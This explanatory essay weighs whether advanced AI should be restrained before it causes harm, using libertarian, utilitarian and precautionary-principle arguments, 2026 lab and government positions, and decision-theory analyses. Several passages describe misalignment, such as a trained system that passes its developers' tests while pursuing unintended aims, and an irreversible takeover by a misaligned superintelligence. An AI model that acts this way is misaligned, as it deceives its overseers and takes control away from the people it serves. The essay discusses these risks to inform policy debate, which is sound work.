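# Should Advanced AI Be Opposed Before It Has Done Harm? Libertarian, Utilitarian and Practical Arguments

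## The question and the terms it needs

Precautionary restraint of artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting AI development because of harm it may cause, before that harm occurs. Some AI researchers, campaigners and philosophers want such restraint for the most advanced systems. Critics reply that somebody will build the technology anyway, that restraint violates the liberty of people who have harmed no one, or that it causes more deaths than it prevents.

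Suppose a company is training an AI system more capable than any before it. The company pays for its own computers and electricity, its staff work there by choice, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Somebody proposes to stop the training run, even though it has no victims so far. The company cannot show that the system will never harm anyone.

### What the company is trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Writers define these terms differently. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, apply the word AGI to any system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The blogger natezsharpe, in *What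 if we just…didn't build AGI?*, reserves it for a system that matches the smartest humans, works on its own for over a month, runs at least five times as fast as a person, copies easily and costs less than human labour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to define either term precisely because his argument does not depend on exact definitions. The choice of definition can matter a lot for policy, since someone who opposes only AGI in natezsharpe's sense might not object to a system that Scher and colleagues would already want to halt.

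Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. It is a real possibility because a modern AI's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules engineers write line by line. An automated process adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and the behaviour emerges from them. Nobody can set a goal by hand, as Scher and colleagues point out, or tell with certainty how the system would act in situations unlike its training. So a system might pass every test its developer can think of and still pursue aims its developer did not intend.

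An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, but not a pandemic that kills a billion people and from which civilisation recovers. Scher and colleagues make much the same distinction when they write that humanity could probably survive AI-driven wars, economic upheaval and engineered pathogens, but not systems capable enough to disempower it permanently.

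In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, the computer scientist Dawn Song, added that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Largely on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than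 top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. These estimates are uncertain. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters gave only even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029, and METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it isn't evidence that a slowdown would fail.

### Five things people call opposition

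The person who wants to stop the training run might have any of these in mind:

1. Arguing in public that the company should not build the system.
2. Refusing to take part, as an employee, investor or supplier.
3. Setting conditions on development, such as outside inspection or safety tests, and letting the work go on if the company meets them.
4. A moratorium, which is a halt to some or all AI development for a set time or until conditions are met.
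5. A ban that states enforce, with inspections and penalties.

An argument can defeat one of these forms of opposition without affecting the rest. The objection that nobody may use force against a developer who has harmed no one applies to a state ban, a compulsory moratorium and conditions written into law. It does not apply to an engineer who resigns in protest, and anybody who takes liberty seriously has to defend the engineer's right to do so. The objection that opposition is futile applies more to a single resignation, which changes little if a rival's staff carry on, than to a global ban, which supporters propose precisely because it would bind the rivals too. Longer delays also do more harm, so a good reason to reject a fifty-year ban may not justify rejecting a six-month moratorium.

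These terms overlap. A condition that no company can meet is in effect a ban, whatever it is called. A company can also impose a condition or a halt on itself, which removes questions about force but makes questions about its rivals more pressing.

### Who asks for what

The most sweeping demand comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would leave today's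 safe applications in use and postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signers include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). By the definitions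 above, it is a moratorium with no fixed end. In a US poll that FLI released, 64% of respondents agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. However, FLI is a party to the dispute, and asking people whether to wait until something is safe tends to encourage agreement.

The companies have moved toward restraint but not a halt. *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).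 The essay holds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports how Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops improved versions of itself, and then a general slowdown or "pause". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the slower pace but said that pacing does not mean stopping. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would write the rules for everyone.

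At the end of November Anthropic said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop, and after the offer he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

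President Donald Trump has resisted most of this. On 14 September he dismissed the push for guardrails, saying all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes this resistance to rivalry with China. Two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump announced that he and company leaders had signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" but has "bad elements" that need careful management, and that the United States would oppose regulation that stifles it.

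News organisations disagree about one word of that speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Opposing globalist regulation would rule out a treaty but leave room for strict American law, while opposing robust regulation would rule out both.

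### Who has not yet acted

"Before it has done harm" hides an ambiguity, because three different actors could do the harm.

Companies that train AI models are already acting in ways that have consequences for other people, even though the harm has not occurred. The argument about developers is therefore largely about risk imposition, which means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A philosopher may ask whether imposing a risk is already a wrong. An economist would more likely call it an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it, and ask who should pay.

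The misuser is a person who uses a system somebody else built to carry out an attack, for instance by designing a pathogen. Before the attack, this person has done nothing and may not have formed the plan. Halting the developer to prevent misuse restricts one party because another might commit a crime, somewhat like closing a chemical supplier because a customer might be a poisoner.

The AI itself may also act against people without instructions from anyone. Before training, the system does not exist, so no one can warn, deter or punish it. If Scher and colleagues are right that a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, people can prevent the harm only before it acts. Waiting for a first offence, as the law does with most people, would be useless in this case.

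In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that both misuse and loss of control depend on what the developer does. Whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained and inspected it. Amodei therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If that is right, conditions on developers could prevent most of the harm. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence, so no condition short of not building it would be enough for now. Much of the disagreement between people who want conditions and people who want a ban is about whether developers can currently make such a system safe.

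### Three tests

The practical test is whether opposition would achieve its aim. The best-known argument that it would not is the inevitability thesis, the claim that advanced AI will be built whatever policies are adopted. Even if the thesis is false, a particular campaign could fail or backfire.

Libertarians ask whether opposing advanced AI respects rights and liberty. Libertarianism is a family of political views that give priority to individual freedom and leave the state little to do beyond protecting people and their property. Rights-based libertarians, such as Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard, hold that people own themselves and what they justly acquire, and that good results do not justify violating those rights. Many of them accept the non-aggression principle, the rule that force may be used only against those who start or threaten force. Consequence-based libertarians, such as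 Milton Friedman, defend free markets and small government mainly because people fare better under them. They presume against regulation but may accept it given evidence of a large externality that markets and courts cannot handle. Rights-based libertarians would instead need evidence that the developer is violating someone's rights or threatening to.

A utilitarian asks whether opposing advanced AI would produce the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Since nobody knows how AI will turn out, utilitarians multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get an expected value. A 10% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive comes to 800 million expected deaths, which a utilitarian must compare with the deaths that delay would cause by postponing AI-made medicine.

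Whether 800 million is the right figure depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choice, so extinction also means the loss of every later generation. For the sake of analysis, Bostrom takes a narrow person-affecting view that considers only people now alive. On that view, he rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares our situation to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. The patient may have reason to wait for a better surgeon, but not for very long. Counting future generations weakens the analogy, because humanity as a whole does not have to die of old age.

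A policy can pass one test and fail another. A rights-based libertarian can agree that a ban would work and save lives but still reject it because it violates property rights. A utilitarian can acknowledge that violation and support the ban anyway. A policy that fails the practical test usually fails the utilitarian one too, because a ban that stops nobody imposes burdens without any benefit. Failing the practical test does not settle whether an engineer should take part, since someone who thinks the work is wrong may refuse it even knowing that a replacement will do it.

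None of the tests settles who has to prove what when the facts are missing, and in the case of the training run, neither side has them. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven that the harm will occur.

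## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. West Germany built its environmental policy on a version of it in the mid-1970s. In 1982 the United Nations adopted a World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead until their possible harms are fully understood. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) reported variations on the idea in at least fourteen international documents.

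The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This removes one excuse for inaction but does not require states to act, and they can still decline a measure they find too expensive.

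In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators went further at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The participants wanted this approach for "all human endeavors", not only chemicals, but theirs is a private statement with no legal force.

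The European Union's version does have legal force. EU law has required environmental policy to follow the principle since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, but does not define it. In a 1998 ruling on a ban on British beef exports during the "mad cow" crisis, the EU's Court of Justice held that institutions may act against an uncertain health risk before its full seriousness is clear. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) then told officials to start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They may invoke the principle only if they have identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the size of the risk. Any measures they take must be proportionate, consistent with those in similar fields and open to review, and they must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. Funding research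 can be enough, while a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but "the sole possible response" in others.

Like the Statement on Superintelligence, the Commission makes the end of a restriction depend on what scientists have learned rather than on a date. It also wants officials to consider the views of a credible minority of scientists, so under these guidelines people worried about AI would not need a scientific consensus to support them.

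The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, requires caution in particular laws, such as the Clean Air Act with its "adequate margin of safety", but it has never adopted a general precautionary principle. John Graham, a senior regulatory official under George W. Bush, called the idea mythical, "like a unicorn".

### What damage, how much evidence, what remedy

All of these texts share a structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the economist Alan Randall's account of it, which is roughly that when evidence stronger than some level E points to a threat worse than some level T, people should apply a remedy stronger than some level R. Lowering E or T, or raising R, makes the principle stronger. Few people would object to a rule that set T at human extinction, E at a mechanism that most experts accept and R at independent testing.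 A rule that set T at any harm to health, E at a mere possibility and R at a ban would stop anyone from training an AI model, even one that reads X-rays.

The law professor Richard Stewart, as Sunstein reports, distinguishes four versions, which would treat a frontier training run very differently:

| Version | Rule | What it would mean for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty alone does not rule out regulating an activity that risks substantial harm | Lawmakers may require safety tests although nobody has shown that the system is dangerous |
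| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A cap on computing power, well below the level that experts expect to be dangerous |
| Best available technology | Require the best available safeguards unless the developer shows that there is no appreciable risk | The strongest known containment and monitoring |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the developer shows that there is no appreciable risk | No training until the company has shown that the system will be safe |

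Scher and colleagues' draft agreement belongs in the bottom row, while much of what Amodei proposes belongs higher up. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the principle does not by itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof, so anyone who cites it to support a ban still has to argue for the version in the bottom row. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that versions run from weak to strong, giving the example of navigation, where people combine several kinds of precaution that no single scale can rank.

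Choosing E is especially hard for AI. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland 2026) shows why for a different risk, that of creating machines that can suffer. If precautions start at a certain probability of sentience, estimates are too imprecise for anyone to say with confidence whether a system has reached it. A simpler rule would be never to build an AI whose consciousness is uncertain, but people also disagree about which cases are uncertain. McClelland proposes asking instead whether the system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which researchers have a better chance of settling. Estimates of the chance that AGI would kill everyone have much the same weakness, so a regulator could similarly tie restraint to a measurable capability, such as automating AI research, instead of a probability of catastrophe.

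### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle. He objects to a strong version that requires regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment that has some minimal scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because regulation creates risks too, the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between.

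This objection applies directly to AI. Suppose a ban on AGI would delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease by twenty years. Some people who would have received the cure would die without it. The evidence for this threat to human health is speculative, but the strong principle does not require better evidence. The principle therefore prohibits the ban, yet it also requires the ban because AGI might kill people.

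Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and tend to assume that nature is benign. A death that an AI system causes looks like a loss, while a death from a disease that AI might have cured looks like the normal course of events. He thinks people also neglect probability when an outcome is frightening enough, as extinction is.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions of the principle cover only serious harm and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The first point does not help with AI if the threshold is the one in the Rio Declaration. Deaths from a delayed cure are serious, and irreversible for the people who die, so a ban can meet that threshold too. Raising the threshold to human extinction would exclude a delayed cure and still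 cover an AI takeover. But a ban would meet even that threshold if advanced AI would have stopped an engineered pandemic that otherwise kills everyone. Supporters of the ban would then have to argue that this scenario is less likely than a takeover, which requires the comparison of probabilities that the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Peterson's proof

Sunstein objects that the principle conflicts with itself. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem sets out the four premises of the stronger of Peterson's two theorems in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). A "fatal" outcome here is one bad enough to trigger the principle.

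1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the safer act is better, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a merely acceptable one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance: an act that turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world is not worse.
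4. Total order: preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive.

Peterson proves that nobody can hold all four. A simplified case shows why. A company can train a system quickly, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or slowly, which lowers both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of an early cure for cancer. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in risk exactly makes up for the lower chance of an early cure. If that reduction is five percentage points, the fast plan with a 10% risk and the slow plan with a 5% risk are equally good. But by the precaution premise, the slow plan is better because it is much less likely to be fatal, so the two plans can't be equally good.

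Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. Believers in precaution put fatal outcomes in a separate class because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so they never accepted the condition. Boyer-Kassem adds that the proof requires a full list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has one, as with chlorofluorocarbons, which nobody expected to damage the ozone layer. The philosopher Rush Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers that impossibility results still hold with a much weaker Archimedean condition and with outcomes that people cannot rank against each other.

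The theorem does not rule out other uses of the principle, and Peterson allows that the principle can guide beliefs or limit which decision rules people use. The theorem is useful in the AI dispute because it shows that someone who would accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in return for enough medical progress cannot also hold that the safer option should always be chosen. Refusing that trade in every case means giving up medical progress, however great, for any reduction in risk large enough to count.

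### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is hard to defend as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, following maximin means choosing the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable. Second, the decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the options ruled out by maximin must have unacceptable outcomes, which implies that the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. Fourth, the outcomes considered must be realistic.

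AGI meets the condition of unknown probabilities fairly well. There are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate, and if Amodei is right that the danger depends on how developers behave, there may be no fixed probability to find. But rough estimates are still possible, and maximin ignores them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction between 1% and 50%, for example, expects between 80 million and 4 billion deaths among people now alive. The philosopher Greg Bognar would instead treat the possible outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value. For AGI, the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Listing only "good" and "extinction" gives a 50% risk of extinction, while adding "mediocre" lowers it to 33%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the precautionary principle on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities.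 On that approach, a person could give extra weight to the worst case even with good estimates, so it would matter less whether the probabilities were unknown.

Of the conditions, AGI fits the one about gains least well. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people give up a modest premium to rule out ruin. The gains from AGI might include cures for most of what now kills people, which would matter a great deal to Bostrom's heart patient. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. AGI could then meet the condition however large the gains are, but only for people who already think extinction is that bad. The condition is also easier to meet if restraint means giving up less. Scher and colleagues would keep today's safe applications, so their agreement would give up only the gains that require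 more advanced systems.

Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, but it is less clear whether the worst case of restraint is acceptable. If a ban holds, people go on dying of today's diseases, which is bad but familiar. The ban could also fail because somebody builds the system in secret. The table below uses invented values of 100 for a successful AGI, 0 for the world as it is and −1,000 for extinction.

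| | AGI is safe; ban holds | AGI is deadly; ban holds | AGI is deadly; ban fails | AGI is safe if built openly, deadly if built in secret; ban fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the ban is certain to hold, only the two left-hand columns matter. The worst outcome is then −1,000 for building and 0 for banning, so banning is the maximin choice. If the third column is also possible, the worst outcome is −1,000 for both, and the two options tie under maximin.

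A related rule, minimax regret, can still favour a ban. An option's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff in the same column, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Over the first three columns, the largest regret is 100 for banning and 1,000 for building, so the rule selects the ban even though it might not work. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favour this rule partly because it supports precautions of doubtful effectiveness when the potential damage is large. But in the fourth column, a ban drives the work to careless secret developers, which raises the ban's largest regret to 1,100, so the rule selects building. With extinction at −1,000, adding the fourth column reverses the result for any value of a successful AGI between 0 and 1,000. Above 1,000, the rule selects building even without the fourth column.

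So the recommendation depends on which columns count as realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based on considerations such as explanatory power, analogy or precedent, and that even a very improbable threat can be plausible. Misaligned superintelligence has a mechanism, since developers cannot set a system's goals by hand, but it has no precedent. How much the behaviour of today's systems adds to its plausibility is a question about evidence. A secret project also has a mechanism, and it has precedents in secret weapons programmes. It seems hard to count the takeover scenario as realistic and exclude the secret project.

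Changing the length of a halt also makes one of Gardiner's conditions easier to meet and another harder. A six-month moratorium gives up little, but the company trains the system afterwards anyway, so extinction is still possible. A permanent ban does more to rule out extinction but gives up far more of the gains.

### Steel's tests

The philosopher Daniel Steel keeps the principle but requires every version of it to pass two tests, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Consistency means the version must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test. Steel would have regulators pick a safety target first, then demand as little evidence of danger as they can without making the rule inconsistent.

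The rule "restrict anything that might cause many deaths" recommends a ban on AGI. But the ban might also cause many deaths by delaying medicine, so the rule recommends against the ban too and fails the consistency test. Under the rule "restrict anything that could cause human extinction by a scientifically plausible mechanism", a ban passes the test unless the ban itself could lead to extinction by such a mechanism, such as the secret project in the table. If it could, Steel's method requires a higher standard of evidence, one that the takeover scenario meets and the secret project does not. Nobody has yet shown where that standard would lie for AGI.

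Supporters of restraint disagree about whether a ban passes Steel's efficiency test. If outside inspection and careful training would meet the safety target, as Amodei's view implies, a ban is needlessly burdensome and fails the test. Scher and colleagues think that only not building superintelligence would meet the target at present, which would make a ban the least burdensome precaution that works. Steel's tests can't settle this factual dispute, but under them it isn't enough to defend a ban by showing that the danger is grave.

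### Catastrophe and ruin

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein also proposed replacing the strong principle with an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators give special weight to the worst case when the harm would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. They must still count the precaution's costs and any new risks it creates. A later article, *Maximin* (2020), warns that some technologies also offer an unknown chance of an extraordinarily good result, a "miracle", and that eliminating the worst case may eliminate the miracle too. AGI's supporters and opponents largely agree that it could bring either, so even this narrower principle requires weighing the possible catastrophe against the possible miracle.

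Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues thought that the ordinary weighing of harms against benefits fails for one class of risks. In their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they reserve the principle for risks of ruin, meaning harm that is both global and irreversible. They exclude nuclear power because they regard its accidents as local. For risks of ruin, they require near-certainty of safety and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

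The argument depends on the risk being repeated. If each exposure carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per exposure, the chance of surviving a hundred is about 37%, and it approaches zero as the exposures continue. A benefit that seems to justify a 1% risk once doesn't justify taking that risk repeatedly, because ruin ends all later benefits.

If every new frontier model is another exposure, this is a serious argument against carrying on as usual. But ruin becomes certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. Suppose the first model carries a 1% risk and each later model carries half the risk of the one before. The chance of surviving an endless series of models is then about 98%. Whether the risk from AI stays constant or shrinks depends on whether safety improves faster than capabilities add danger.

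Restraint also exposes humanity to repeated risks. If nuclear war and pandemics together carried an illustrative 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years would also be about 37%. If advanced AI would reduce those risks, the ruin argument gives a reason to build it eventually. The argument would still support a delay if the risk from AI fell by more than the total risk from other sources during that time.

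### Freedom to innovate as the default

Some writers start from the opposite presumption. The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle. He argues that because the freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, people who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. Under his principle, they must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and give known threats to health priority over hypothetical ones.

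Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, defends "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. Under this approach, developers may experiment by default, and society deals with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Thierer worries that basing policy on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best ones from happening. But he accepts that a threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm could justify some precaution. An AI takeover would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it may not look tangible or immediate until it is too late to stop, so it is unclear whether the exception covers AGI.

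Past cases are some evidence against Thierer's default. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel reviewed such cases and found that regulators repeatedly acted too late, while alleged overreactions often involved no regulation at all or only a mild measure, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin in the United States. Regulation tends to be delayed because the economic gains are immediate and go to influential parties, while the harms are distant and uncertain.

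That is decent evidence for weak precaution but much weaker evidence for banning AGI, because a ban would have far greater downsides than a label. Reviews like Steel's may also miss some of the harms of caution, since nobody can identify the people who died because a drug was never invented.

### What a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof determines what happens when the numbers in a cost-benefit comparison are too uncertain to give an answer. Suppose the benefits of the training run outweigh its risks as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5%, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 20%. Under More's rule, the opponents must show that the chance is above 5%. They can't, so the run goes ahead. Under the Wingspread rule, the company must show that the chance is below 5%. The company can't do that either, so the run stops. If the evidence allowed only 1% to 4%,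 the run would go ahead under both rules, and if it allowed only 6% to 20%, the run would stop under both.

As a utilitarian might argue, a single impartial decision-maker with all the information would need no default and could act on a best estimate from the range. In practice, the company knows most about its system and profits from approval. It does better by not investigating if the public has to prove danger, but has a reason to do the research if it must prove safety itself. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri makes this point about regulation in general.

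Under European law, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, but the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that theirs are safe, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. A supporter of restraint would treat AGI like medicines and require its developers to show that it is safe.

But the comparison has a weakness. A drug company can begin with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. An AI developer can test a weak model, but the results may not carry over to a much more capable one, and building the capable one to test it may itself be dangerous. If nobody can currently show that a superintelligence would be safe, as Scher and colleagues believe, reversing the burden of proof amounts to a ban.

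David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, applies the precautionary principle to AGI and argues that nobody has established the long-term value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face extinction risks of their own making. In Klotz's view, even a well-aligned AGI would carry such risks, because they come from powerful general problem-solving itself. Klotz concludes that developers have the burden of proving that the risks are manageable, but that this does not prohibit AGI.

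The conclusion goes further than the principle Klotz cites for it. The version Klotz calls the "strongest formulation" is close to the Rio wording, which most writers class as weak and which does not mention the burden of proof. Versions like Wingspread are the ones that reverse that burden. Klotz calls one objection the most compelling, that intelligence could also prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting asteroids and curing diseases. Part of Klotz's reply is that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. But humans have not wiped themselves out either, so by that standard both sides lack proof. Klotz acknowledges that the evolutionary evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. It is also little help in deciding whether to train a particular system this decade.

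How much a reversed burden of proof would restrict developers depends on the standard they must meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that advocates of reversal usually demand evidence up to some threshold, not absolute certainty. A standard of "no appreciable risk" or "broad scientific consensus" would stop far more training runs than "safer than the alternatives". Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. Opponents would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, though not proof, and developers would then have to provide certain information to get approval. For the training run, opponents could point to the difficulty of setting an AI system's goals, and the company would then have to open the system to outside testers before going further.

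## Waiting for evidence: what AI systems have done and what waiting can show

Sharing the burden of proof still means deciding on today's evidence. Many people would rather let the company train its system, watch what happens and regulate any harm that occurs. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took roughly this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him alongside others who wanted to wait, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado. Casado opposed new rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

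The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Rules that lawmakers write before seeing any harm rest on guesses, so they block good uses and may miss the real danger.
2. If advanced AI is dangerous, it will first do harm that people can recover from.
3. That early harm will be informative about what is wrong and how much worse it could get.
4. Institutions will respond before it does get much worse.

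Aviation fits this pattern well. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, investigators can usually tell from the wreckage what failed, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft within days. Even so, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash.

The first premise is partly right about AI. SB 1047 identified risky models by the computing power and money used to train them, and Casper and colleagues accept that both can be poor proxies for danger. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold also lets through more capable models every year. But a bad early rule does lasting damage only if lawmakers can't repeal it, while the other three premises have to hold before the first catastrophe.

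### Early control and late control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could have planned its streets so that few residents would need a car, but hardly anyone foresaw the traffic and smog. By 1970 these problems were well known, but many people already lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

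Late control could be harder still with AI. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company has published them, and switching off a system that hospitals and banks rely on would itself do harm. Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That principle favours keeping a model on the company's own servers, where the company can withdraw it, and a moratorium that expires over a permanent ban.

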